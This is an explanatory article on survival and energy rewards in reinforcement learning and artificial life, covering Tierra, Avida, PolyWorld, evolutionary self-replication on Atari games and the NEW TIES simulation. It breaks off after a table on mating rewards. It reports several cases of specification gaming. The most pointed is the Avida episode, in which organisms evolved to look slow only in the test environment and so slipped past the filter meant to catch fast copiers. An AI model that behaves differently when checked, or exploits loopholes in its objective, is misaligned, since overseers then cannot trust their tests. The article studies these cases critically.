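# Rewards based on survival or energy, and the strategies that emerge from them

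## What survival rewards and energy rewards are

A survival reward is a number that a learning program receives for staying alive in its world, or loses when it dies. An energy reward is a number computed from the energy that the program's body gains, spends or holds. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Both also borrow from biology. Animals acquired their skills under pressure to eat and avoid death, so a simulated creature or a robot under similar pressure might acquire skills that nobody taught it. Researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers and other built systems), robotics and neuroscience have all tried versions of this. The results depend heavily on details that are easy to overlook, especially exactly what the program is rewarded for and how much the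 designer fixed beforehand.

### A forager on a grid

Suppose a small creature lives on a square grid where plants grow. The part of the creature that makes decisions is the *agent*. Everything the agent cannot change at will is its *environment*, including the plants and the creature's own stomach. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (which nearby squares hold plants and how much energy is left) and picks one action (move one square, eat, or stay idle). Its *policy* is the rule that links observations to actions, and learning means changing this rule. The policy often gives each action a probability. For instance, when energy is low and there is a plant to the north, the agent might move north nine times in ten.

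The creature also needs rules for gaining and losing energy. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), which simulates foragers on a grid, uses a simple set. A creature starts with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 at every step and another 1.0 for any action other than idling. Eating a plant restores 20 units, up to a maximum of 200, and the creature dies when its energy falls below zero. A forager that keeps walking and finds nothing therefore dies after about 60 steps, while one that only idles lasts about 650. One plant, minus the energy used to eat it, provides enough for about 17 more steps of walking.

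None of these rules contains a reward. The *reward function* is a separate rule that gives the agent a number after each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of those numbers. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) notes that an engineer supplies this function in artificial intelligence, whereas accounts of animal learning ultimately attribute it to evolution.

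The sum itself is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps about 37% of its value. Without discounting, a creature that could live forever might collect an infinite total reward under many different policies, and the algorithm could not rank them.

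An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end, after which the simulation resets. When the forager dies, the episode ends and it receives no more rewards. A survival reward depends on this cut-off. If the forager could not die, a reward of one point per step would give every policy the same return, 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99, and the forager would have nothing to learn from. With death, a life of K steps has a return of (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ), which increases with K. If the reward is instead −1 per step and there are no other rewards, the forager gets a higher return by dying early.

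### Fitness and reward

Fitness is a score for a whole life. In biology it is roughly the number of offspring an animal leaves; for the forager it could be the number of plants it eats. Singh, Lewis and colleagues formally separate fitness from reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their fitness function F takes the complete history h of an agent's life and returns one number, F(h). The reward function produces numbers during that life, which the agent learns from. The agent doesn't need to receive its fitness score.

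A *fitness-based reward* matches the fitness measure. Here it gives one point per plant, so the points from a lifetime add up to F(h). Singh and colleagues find that a different reward function can lead to higher fitness, although the fitness-based reward looks like the obvious choice.

Even with a fitness-based reward, an agent that discounts future rewards optimises something different from fitness, because γ is a setting of the learning agent and is not part of the fitness calculation. Say the forager can eat the last plant in a patch now, or leave it to seed and eat three plants there 200 steps later. Waiting scores three times as much on the fitness measure. At γ = 0.99, however, the three later plants have a discounted value of about 0.4 points, compared with 1 point for eating the plant now, so the learning algorithm favours eating now.

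### Three arrangements that look alike

Even when the creature, the grid, the plants and death by starvation are the same, at least three things could be shaping the creature's behaviour.

**Selection without reward.** *Selection* is the process by which agents that survive and reproduce leave more copies. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a world with selection but "no notion of rewards". A creature that keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough reproduces, and one whose energy falls too low dies. Each offspring inherits its parent's policy, a neural network, with small random changes. Foraging improves across generations because networks that find food leave more descendants. Nobody writes down a fitness function either. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement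 Learning* (2020), it emerges from survival and reproduction in such a world.

A survival threshold is also much coarser than a reward. Hamidi and Deacon describe it as binary, viable or not, with no gradient for a learner to follow. A forager with 5 units of energy and one with 150 are both alive, and the rule for death makes no distinction between them.

**A reward for survival or energy.** Now the forager learns during its own life, or over many repeated lives, from numbers. A *survival signal* is a reward for remaining alive or a penalty for dying, such as one point per step. An *energy signal* is a reward computed from energy, and here the designer has choices that do not amount to the same thing:

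- A reward for energy *gained* favours eating and puts no price on wasted walking, except in so far as exhaustion ends the meals.
- A penalty for energy *spent*, with nothing else, favours standing still.
- A reward for energy *held* favours a full stomach at every step, perhaps well beyond what the creature needs.

Rewarding the change in energy at each step counts both gains and losses. Without discounting, these rewards add up over a life to the final energy minus the starting energy, so a forager that starves after 60 steps and one that eats for 6,000 steps and then starves both score about −65.

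**An energy limit beside another reward.** Suppose the designer rewards the forager with one point for each square it visits for the first time, and gives no reward for eating. The forager still uses up energy, and it can't visit more squares if it starves, so it can learn to eat in order to explore longer. An *energy limit* stops or kills an agent that has no energy left, but attaches no reward to the energy. Milder limits can restrict an agent's actions without killing it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes limiting the energy of agents whose reward is for something else, such as curiosity, and is computed only from their own observations. Such agents can settle into a stable routine and stop exploring, and the paper proposes testing whether scarcity makes those routines unsustainable.

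Watching the forager often won't reveal which arrangement produced its behavior. Suppose it starts eating far more than it needs. If selection shaped the habit, it spread because creatures that had it left more offspring. If the forager gets an energy reward, overeating raised its return directly. If it has an energy limit and a reward for exploring, the extra reserves made long trips possible. Interventions can separate these explanations. For example, the designer could stop rewarding visits to new squares and let learning continue. The explorer would then lose its reason to stock up, while the creature shaped by selection would carry on as before, since it never received a reward. Real systems also mix these arrangements, and each part then needs its own explanation.

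### Why designers like them

A survival reward can give a creature one point for each step it stays alive. The designer then doesn't have to set separate rewards for turning towards food, remembering a patch, resting, and leaving a patch before it runs out. Each of those values would be a guess that could be wrong. The survival reward is simple to program and easy to justify, because a forager must be alive to do anything else the designer wants. Its main advantage is that it doesn't prescribe a method. A creature that searches in spirals gets the same reward as one that waits beside a fast-growing plant, if they live equally long.

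*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects to the manual effort of designing rewards, networks and learning algorithms. It argues for using life, death and replication instead, with no reward at all. Other researchers keep the reward and claim that maximising a simple one could be enough for intelligence.

However, much of the design effort moves from the reward to the world. If the forager's passive energy loss rises from 0.1 to 1.0 units per step, an idle creature lasts 65 steps instead of 650, so waiting for a plant to grow nearby no longer works. The best policy changes even though the reward function stays the same. Hamon and colleagues likewise had to tune the settings of their reward-free world to make it stable, because runaway growth of food and population can easily end in collapse. The simplicity of the reward is therefore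 a poor guide to how much the designer decided in the rest of the program.

### What counts as an emergent strategy

An *emergent strategy* is a behaviour that arises through learning or selection without being specified in the program or the reward function. If a forager receives one point of reward per plant eaten, eating is not emergent, however well the forager does it. A habit of visiting four patches in rotation, so that each has time to regrow, would be emergent, unless the designer added a reward for rotating between patches.

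An emergent strategy can be dull, or useless to the designer. For example, standing still is emergent when the agent earns one point per step alive. Neither the reward nor the program specifies it, but idling uses little energy on this grid, and a forager that has not yet learned to find food lives about ten times longer by staying put. Standing still is not emergent when the reward function penalizes movement, because the agent is then only avoiding the penalty.

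Much of the appeal of survival and energy rewards is that they can produce surprising results, though surprise isn't part of the definition because it depends on the observer. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes Thomas Ray, who built the artificial-life program Tierra, on why he let his digital organisms copy themselves. He expected free evolution to discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". That is a reason to leave the outcome open, but it doesn't guarantee an outcome the designer wanted.

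### Three gaps between the signal and the aim

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of what they want, and it can rise without the designer getting more of what they want. Survival and energy can be proxies, although they seem too basic to stand in for anything else. They can diverge from the designer's purpose at three places, and a system can fail at one of these while being sound at the other two.

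**The aim gap** is the difference between what the designer wants and survival or energy itself. Suppose the designer wants the forager to clear the whole grid of weeds, which are its food. If the forager settles beside one fast-growing patch and eats just enough, it survives forever but leaves most of the grid overgrown.

The gap widens when many agents share a task. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of robot groups that evolve while they operate, describes robots meant to bring as much food as possible back to a nest. Each robot judges its own performance, and every robot may rate the larger food patch best, even though the group might collect more if some went elsewhere. The review also warns that a group that adapts on its own may develop in ways its users don't want.

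The **reward gap** is the mismatch between survival and the reward actually given. Suppose the designer needs the forager alive at step 1,000 and gives it one point per step, undiscounted. A cautious policy always lasts exactly 600 steps. A bold policy reaches step 1,000 half the time and otherwise dies at step 100, for an average of 550 points. The cautious policy therefore earns more points on average, although it never keeps the forager alive to step 1,000.

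One remedy is to make the value of an action a probability from the start. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) does this for intensive care: the value of a treatment step is the probability that the patient survives the stay, given that step now and the policy afterwards. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the same kind of goal, the probability that an agent is alive at every step up to some horizon, and asks which ordinary reward function would serve it. His answer is the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next step:

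rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1 | state at t)

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the rewards along one course of life add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. The agent, though, maximises the average of these sums over all the courses its policy might lead to, and an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. By maximising Yoshida's reward, the agent therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of its survival probability, which is close to maximising that probability but not the same.

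The difference can change which policy an agent learns. For example, a steady policy might always lead to a life with a 50% chance of survival, while a gambling policy leads, with equal odds, to a life with a 99% chance or one with a 10% chance. Gambling gives the better overall chance of survival, 54.5%, but its average logarithm is worse, about −1.16 against −0.69, so an agent with the logarithmic reward learns the steady policy. The designer also has to choose the survival probabilities. In Yoshida's small grid world, the chance is highest at a battery level of 60 out of 100 and falls on either side. Still, he seems right that most earlier work on survival used hand-made rewards that do not guarantee survival strategies.

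Survival is harder to express as a reward when it is a limit to respect rather than a quantity to increase. Hamidi and Deacon argue that no single reward maximised on average can represent the goal of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Suppose the forager gathers 10 plants a day in the open field, with a 10% risk of death, or 4 under the hedge with no risk. If the budget allows a 5% risk, the best plan is to toss a coin each morning, which yields an average of 7 plants. If each plant earns one point and death loses c points, the field is worth 10 − 0.1c and the hedge is worth 4. The agent always chooses the field when c is below 60 and the hedge when c is above 60. At exactly 60 it is indifferent between every mixture of the two, so no penalty makes the coin toss the uniquely best choice. A designer can enforce the limit outside the reward function, but then the reward is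 no longer the whole specification.

**The transfer gap** is the difference between what the agent was rewarded for and what it pursues in new conditions, where "pursues" means only the outcome its behaviour reliably leads to. For example, if every plant in training is green and nothing else is, the forager learns to approach green things. If it is then moved to a grid with green stones, it walks from stone to stone and starves.

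The reward function was correct and never gave a reward for a stone. But while "plant" and "green" always occurred together, the rewards could not teach the creature to separate them. Singh and colleagues expect learning in general to produce something like this, because the values an agent learns in its lifetime capture regularities of its own environment that other environments may not share. If the creature keeps learning on the new grid and lives long enough, the missing rewards may correct the habit. If the designer has frozen the policy after training, as is common, the reward function no longer influences what the creature does.

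The forager among the green stones navigates efficiently but arrives at the wrong thing every time. This differs from incompetence, where a forager fails at what it learned to do, for example by slipping on ice on its way to a plant.

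## Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld: selection with no reward

In the simulated worlds Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld, programs or creatures evolve by selection, and none of them learns from a reward. Tierra comes closest to selection alone. Avida and PolyWorld add bonuses or start-up rules that look more like a fitness measure, so they provide weaker evidence about reward-free worlds.

### Tierra: processor time as energy

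Thomas Ray built Tierra to create life in a computer rather than to imitate it. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treats processor time as energy and memory as space. The inhabitants are short programs in a machine language of 32 instructions. They share a block of memory, the "soup", that holds 60,000 instructions. The programs run on a simulated computer, partly so that a mutating program could never spread to real machines as a virus.

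A circular queue called the slicer allocates energy in the form of processor time, giving each program a short slice in turn. When the soup is about 80% full, a second queue, called the reaper, starts removing the program at its top. New programs join at the bottom, so older programs tend to die first, but a program that makes errors moves up and dies sooner. Most mutations occur during copying, when about one bit flips at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

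Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and only reproduces. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. It executes 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 to make each later one.

A single flipped bit produced the first parasite in Tierra. A jump instruction in a Tierra program carries a short string of ones and zeros, and the processor searches nearby memory for the complementary string. In the ancestor, one such string marks the start of the copying routine. The flipped bit, at instruction 42, turned it into the string that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a daughter of that length, which had no copying routine.

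The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own, but it can beside an ancestor, because Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it finds its neighbour's and runs that. The ancestor executes 813 instructions to copy itself. Scaled down for its shorter length, the parasite should need roughly 460, so with equal slices of processor time it could reproduce almost 1.8 times as often. As parasites multiply, hosts become scarce. The parasites' searches then fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

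Longer runs produced defences and then ways around them:

- **Immune hosts, 79 instructions.** Parasites placed among them soon died out. According to an account of Tierra in the archive of the Ars Electronica festival, immune hosts do not keep a record of their own size and location, and a parasite that runs their code loses its own record too. The host has to measure itself again before every copy, which costs processor time.
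- **A parasite that overcame immunity, 51 instructions.** It settled into a stable cycle with an immune host. Fourteen other variants of the same length could not invade.
- **Hyper-parasites, 80 instructions.** They differ from the ancestor in 19 places. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite. The hyper-parasite's code replaces the parasite's record of what to copy, and from then on the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. This amounts to stealing energy, and it drove the parasites extinct.
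- **Social programs, 61 instructions.** With the parasites gone, most neighbours were close relatives. These programs reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relies on a marker in its neighbour's code. Sharing markers let them be shorter.
- **Cheaters, 27 instructions.** They sit between two social programs and capture the processor as control passes from one to the other.

All of these are emergent strategies, since nothing in the slicer, the reaper or the ancestor refers to other programs. The evidence for them is fairly strong, because Ray saved the genomes and, for several of the relationships, put particular programs together in a fresh soup to see which would survive. But the first parasite depended on Ray's decisions to let programs address each other by pattern and run each other's code. If each program had been able to run only its own code, the 45-instruction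 mutant could not have copied itself.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, expected to tinker with it for perhaps years before anything interesting happened. Instead, Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

### Avida and the test environment

Avida is a later system of self-copying programs in which organisms execute their code faster, and so reproduce sooner, if they perform certain logical operations on numbers. The experimenters choose the operations. This is still selection, because no organism learns from the speed bonus during its life, but it is much closer to a reward for named tasks than anything in Tierra.

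In one experiment, the most valuable task was to determine whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved the ability, using 17 to 43 instructions, and in two cases a mutation along the way had halved the organism's fitness. Only the methods were emergent, since the task was set in advance.

In the best-known Avida story, Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate robustness to mutation from the advantage of copying faster, so he tried to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

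Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce at all, and in the main world they copied faster than their ancestors.

The organisms needed no foresight to do this. Among many random variants, some happened to stop copying themselves when given the test inputs, and Ofria's filter deleted the fast copiers that did not. The filter therefore selected for organisms that looked slow during the test but copied quickly outside it.

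He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main world, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, its exact copies were not tested, because the system ran the test only when a mutation occurred. He finally solved the problem by measuring replication in the main world, where the behaviour of interest took place. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

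Lehman and colleagues include this episode in their collection as an account of Ofria's experience. For the wider research on mutation rates, they cite a 2001 *Nature* paper by Wilke, Ofria and others, published some 17 years before the collection. They describe the collection as first-hand and fact-checked, but the account has no graph of replication rates, no genome of an organism that halted and no count of the runs in which this happened. It is credible testimony that the episode occurred, and the mechanism makes sense, but it is not enough to estimate how quickly or how often test-dependent behaviour evolves.

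The collection as a whole has a similar limit. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. They did not count the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the 32 stories could have come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand. Their conclusion that surprise is common rather than exceptional is therefore stronger than their method supports, though they propose a survey of researchers that would help to settle it. Ordinary papers have the opposite bias and tend to leave surprises out, because surprises are subjective and often have little to do with the research question, and because journals expect authors to report only the final, successful experiment.

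Many of the stories also come from systems with an explicit fitness function. Karl Sims, for example, scored virtual creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. That is good evidence about badly chosen measures, but not about selection without a measure.

### PolyWorld's energy budget

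PolyWorld, from 1994, evolves creatures with bodies and brains instead of bare programs. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat plain where food grows and creatures see their surroundings as a strip of coloured pixels. Each creature's genes set its size, strength, top speed and neural network layout. The network learns during the creature's life without any reward, using a rule that adjusts each connection according to how active the neurons at its two ends are.

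Seven output neurons control the creature's behaviours, which are eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting its field of view and lighting up its front. Every one of them uses energy, including eating. At each time step a creature pays

energy used = strength × (sum of activation × cost for each behaviour + cost of the brain + fixed drain)

A brain with more neurons and connections uses more energy. A strong creature uses more energy in everything it does but wins more fights. A large creature can store more energy but also uses more to move.

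The main transactions work as follows:

- **Eating** requires the creature to be on top of a piece of food. It takes in energy in proportion to how active its eating neuron is.
- **Moving** costs more the faster the creature goes.
- **Fighting** needs only one willing party. The damage depends on the attacker's strength, size, current energy and how hard it attacks.
- **Mating** needs two overlapping creatures that both activate their mating neurons. In the finished version, each parent gives the newborn a fraction of its own energy, and a gene sets that fraction.

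Each creature has two stores of energy. Health-energy keeps it alive, and food-value-energy determines how much energy its carcass provides when eaten. Eating replenishes both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the victim's health-energy. A predator can therefore kill its prey without reducing the carcass's food value.

PolyWorld can use a fitness score early in a run. Random creatures often cannot keep a population going, so until the population can sustain itself by mating, the program may breed replacements from the best performers so far. It scores creatures for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once the population sustains itself, the program stops creating creatures, and only survival and reproduction count. Some runs never needed the score, but in the rest it shaped the population that selection then acted on.

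### The cannibals

In one kind of PolyWorld population, creatures stayed where they were born and mated with, fought, killed and ate their neighbours and relatives. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". According to *Polyworld Movies*, a later page of annotated recordings, these were the only populations he got for some time, and he began to worry.

The cause was an error in the energy rules. Parents lost no energy by reproducing, but each newborn started with a good supply of it, so having children created new food.

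The numbers below are invented to show the effect. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy, and its parents together use 4 units to mate and another 10 to kill and eat it. They eat it at once, when its carcass still holds all 100 units.

| Energy change for the two parents | Newborn's energy is free | Parents supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the newborn | 0 | −100 |
| Mating | −4 | −4 |
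| Killing and eating | −10 | −10 |
| Energy from the carcass | +100 | +100 |
| **Total** | **+86** | **−14** |

Under the original rule, the pair could repeat this indefinitely and never look for a plant. Once parents have to supply the newborn's energy, they can at best get back what they put in, and the energy spent on mating and killing makes every cycle a net loss. The exact numbers matter little, because a pair cannot gain energy by eating a child whose energy came entirely from them.

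An unrelated neighbour can still gain energy by killing the newborn. If a third creature spends the 10 units of energy to kill it, that creature gains 90 while the parents lose 104. The new rule stopped the colony as a whole from gaining free energy, but some individuals can still benefit from killing.

Yaeger reports that with proper energy balancing, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to collect. The later page also reports that the static colonies never came back, though clusters and drifting swarms still formed.

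*Polyworld Movies* explains the strategy's success mainly by the energy in the children, while the original paper identifies nearby mates as the main benefit. In the original paper's experiment, Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures leave behind, and the stay-at-home populations still appeared. This is strong evidence that the colonies did not depend on cannibalism, but weaker evidence that they did not depend on the free energy given to newborns. If newborns still received that energy during the test, a lineage could have survived by breeding alone, with each generation living on its starting supply. Nearby mates and free energy probably both mattered, since a creature that stayed at home had mates within reach and, under the original rule, little reason to leave. Cannibalism is not unique to worlds without a reward; it has also arisen under an explicit reward for surviving genes.

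In one set of runs, Yaeger also replaced natural selection with a fitness function that measured the complexity of each creature's neural activity. *Polyworld Movies* reports that complexity grew to roughly three times the highest level seen in an earlier series of runs under natural selection, but the creatures never paid much attention to the food. Neural complexity was therefore a poor proxy for useful behaviour. The runs do not show that natural selection would have led the creatures to the food, because it had not done well in this setting either.

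### Atari games and robots without a score

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent project, applies the same idea to standard machine learning test problems. It puts small neural networks in a row of cells. At every time step, each living network has some chance of copying itself, with random changes, into one of the two neighbouring cells. If that cell is occupied, no copy is made. Each network also plays its own instance of a game or controls its own simulated robot, and it disappears if it reaches a state the researchers defined as death.

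This favors networks that live longer, even though they receive no reward for it. If the chance of attempting a copy were 1% per step (an invented figure), a network that lived 100 steps would attempt one copy on average, while one that lived 1,500 steps would attempt 15. In the simplest task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th network, the average jumped to 1,500 steps, and soon after the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole. Its copies filled all 32 cells, and selection stopped because no network died to free a cell for a new one.

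In the Atari games, the networks often survived by avoiding the end of the game:

- In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, death meant letting the ball past. The surviving networks found a spot where the paddle could stay still while the computer opponent returned the ball to exactly the same place forever.
- In *Space Invaders*, the game ends when the player has shot every alien. The networks shot all but one and then dodged its fire.
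- In one version of *Boxing*, death meant falling behind on points. Early networks won quickly, but reaching 100 points also ended the match. Later ones scored only when they had to and let the clock run down.
- In a harder version, a single punch received meant death. The networks stood in a corner and kept jabbing, which made the opponent walk into the punches and back away without ever throwing one.

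The researchers then added a metabolism to some tasks, so that a network needed regular energy and could get it only by doing something useful. In *Pong*, the network had to score points, and it found a paddle position from which it scored occasionally and never conceded. In the tank game *BattleZone*, networks without a metabolism drove around aimlessly and avoided the enemy. When each destroyed tank supplied energy, the resulting network destroyed a median of 102 tanks per game.

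Some loopholes remained even with metabolism. A two-jointed robot arm gained energy by touching a target that moved after each touch. It learned to whirl around while folding and extending, sweeping over every place the target could be. When the researchers made movement use energy, the arm switched to the slow, precise reaching they had expected.

Randomness was a more serious problem. When movements in a walking task varied randomly, average lifespans rose and then collapsed, and some populations died out. Each network has only one life, so luck can kill a good network or keep a poor one alive. Populations became stable when only 10% of copies mutated and copies could go into any cell. Because the other 90% are exact copies, a good design gets many lives and is less likely to be lost to bad luck.

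According to the paper, its authors chose the tasks in advance and reported the first solution they obtained for each. This guards against picking only the most entertaining results, but one solution per task is weak evidence of how reliably the method works. Some other environments proved difficult or were hard to express in terms of life and death. The comparisons with reinforcement learning are also loose. The *BattleZone* score matches many published ones, but several methods do better.

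### Do the energy rules amount to a specification?

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* describes its results as arising "without any notion of reward or objectives". That describes the program fairly, since no network receives a score, but it is less convincing as a claim that nobody specified what success means.

In the row of cells, the expected number of copies a network leaves depends on how long it lives, its chance of copying at each step, and how often a neighbouring cell is free. The researchers set the same chance of copying for every network and wrote the rule for death, which determines how long each policy survives. Together, these rules rank every possible policy. In the first *Pong* experiment, an endless rally ranks highest, but when a metabolism is added, regular scoring does. Giving energy for each destroyed tank specifies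 the desired act as clearly as a reward of one point would.

An energy limit sets a level that is good enough, whereas a reward function usually favors getting as much as possible. If each tank earns one point, every further tank is worth something, but an agent with a metabolism needs only enough tanks to avoid starving, and any beyond that help only as a reserve. For example, once the simulated cheetah in the same project ran well enough never to run out of energy, its population stopped dying.

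Tierra gives the best evidence that such rules can steer evolution without specifying any behaviour. Each program gets a time slice proportional to its length raised to a power, which Ray chose. If the power is zero, every program gets the same slice and short ones have the advantage. If it is one, a program twice as long gets twice the time, and the 45-instruction parasite loses the advantage of being short.

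Ray never rewarded a program for being long or short, but his setting for the time slices could select for either. Selection for small size produced the small parasites and the ecology around them. The Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported in 1992 that the smallest self-copying program needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. When the slices favoured long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. With neutral slices, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then jumped to lengths between 400 and 800.

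PolyWorld's geography seems to have influenced behavior in a similar way. In a world with wraparound edges and plenty of food and mates, the successful creatures ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. Where the edges were walls, some populations ran endlessly around the perimeter. Where creatures could fall off the edge and die, they turned in tight circles. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Yaeger was also changing the program throughout the period. The robot arm is a better-controlled comparison, because the only reported change was to the penalty for movement.

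Ray concludes that Tierra's creatures "invent their own fitness functions", and this view has some merit. In most simulated evolution, the program chooses which individuals to copy by applying the same criterion to all of them. Tierra's organisms copy themselves, so an organism's fitness depends on which others are present. A 45-instruction parasite does well among ancestors, fails among immune hosts and cannot reproduce alone. Nobody could have predicted this from the slicer and the reaper.

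That goes too far if it means that the designer's rules stopped mattering, because the parasites still competed for processor time and memory on terms Ray had set. He is right that the rules left the winning strategies open, but this creates a practical problem. A designer can read a reward function and check whether it describes what they want, whereas in a world like Tierra they have to infer the criterion from what survives. Ray quotes a warning from the theorist Cariani that devices that evolve their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours. Removing the reward function leaves the aim gap discussed earlier unchanged and makes it harder to inspect.

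The designer also has to build some aims into the rules because selection would work against them. Continued evolution, for example, requires mutations, but most mutations are harmful. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which digital populations that could evolve their own mutation rate reduced it to zero, which helped in the short run but prevented later adaptation. In PolyWorld the mutation rate is a gene, but Yaeger typically kept it between 0.01 and 0.1, so selection could not push it below 0.01.

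Mating in PolyWorld needs no such protection. A creature that never mates leaves no descendants, so any inherited tendency to avoid mating disappears with it, even though no rule rewards mating. This depends on selection acting on the behaviour that creatures actually show. When agents learn from an energy reward during their lives, as in the NEW TIES simulation, they can learn to stop mating before selection has had time to act.

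## NEW TIES: an energy reward that stopped agents mating

The European Union funded the NEW TIES project to build a simulated society whose agents would develop their own view of their world. Its objectives, as listed in CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, included an "emergence engine" that combined evolution, individual learning and learning from others. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes what happened when evolution and individual learning were used together. The agents learned from an energy reward, which kept the population going for longer than evolution alone. But they also learned to avoid mating, and the population almost died out.

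### The world

The agents live on a grid of 200 by 200 squares. Each run starts with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. One time step is a day. Every action, including doing nothing, uses energy, and an agent dies when it runs out of energy or reaches the age of 7,300 days. Agents can mate from the age of 1,000 days, but only if another adult is within reach, one of them proposes and the other accepts.

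Nothing else in the program creates new agents, so the population can shrink to zero. Mating fails while the population exceeds about 2,000, because the researchers did not have the resources to simulate many more agents.

The agents can tell the two kinds of plant apart, but they start with no tendency to choose the edible kind. A poisonous plant drains twice as much energy as an edible one provides in the first setup, and the same amount in the second. At the starting mix, an agent that ate every plant it came across would eat about five poisonous plants for every four edible ones. If an edible plant provides 1 unit of energy, those nine meals would change the agent's energy by 4 − 10 = −6 units in the first setup and 4 − 5 = −1 in the second, not counting the energy used in walking. For an agent to gain as much energy from eating as it loses, edible plants must make up two-thirds of its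 meals in the first setup and half in the second.

### Inherited and learned preferences

Each agent makes its decisions with a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a plant ahead. At some forks it picks a branch at random, with odds determined by two sets of numbers, one of which is inherited and stays fixed for life. A child gets its mother's tree with one random branch replaced by a branch from its father's. It also gets the inherited numbers attached to these branches, occasionally with a small random change.

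The learned numbers start at zero and change through SARSA, a reinforcement learning rule. For each situation s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow. After acting, it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the next situation and action, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The estimate rises if an action turns out better than estimated and falls if it turns out worse. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The NEW TIES version also applies part of each correction to the actions just before. Newborn agents act at random half the time, which lets them try things out. By the age of 2,000 days, they do this only 5% of the time.

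What an agent learns disappears when it dies. Its children start from the tree it had at birth and have to learn everything again.

The rule for combining the two sets of numbers favours learning. The odds of taking a branch are proportional to

l × (1 + g)

where l is the learned number and g the inherited one, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Even the strongest inherited inclination can therefore only double a branch's weight, whereas a negative learned value rules the branch out if any alternative has a positive one. If all the learned values are negative, the agent takes the least bad option.

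### Why mating counts as a loss

In the basic version, the reward for an action depends on how much energy the agent gains or loses by it. Each parent donates a third of its current energy to a newborn to give it a viable start.

Suppose one parent has 900 units of energy and the other has 600 (invented numbers). They give 300 and 200, so their child starts with 500 and the three still have 1,500 units between them. But each parent's reward counts only its own energy, so mating earns −300 for one and −200 for the other. PolyWorld also needed parents to supply their child's starting energy, to stop creatures from farming their own children for food. In NEW TIES, a similar rule penalizes mating because energy is also the reward.

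The table is for the richer parent, assuming that an edible plant provides 30 units of energy, idling uses 1 and moving uses 2. Each learned value starts at zero, and the agent tries each action once, with α = 0.1 and ignoring what happens after the action.

| Action | Energy change | Learned value with the energy reward | Learned value if mating earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat an edible plant | +30 | +3 | +3 |
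| Do nothing | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Move | −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mate | −300 | −30 | 0 |

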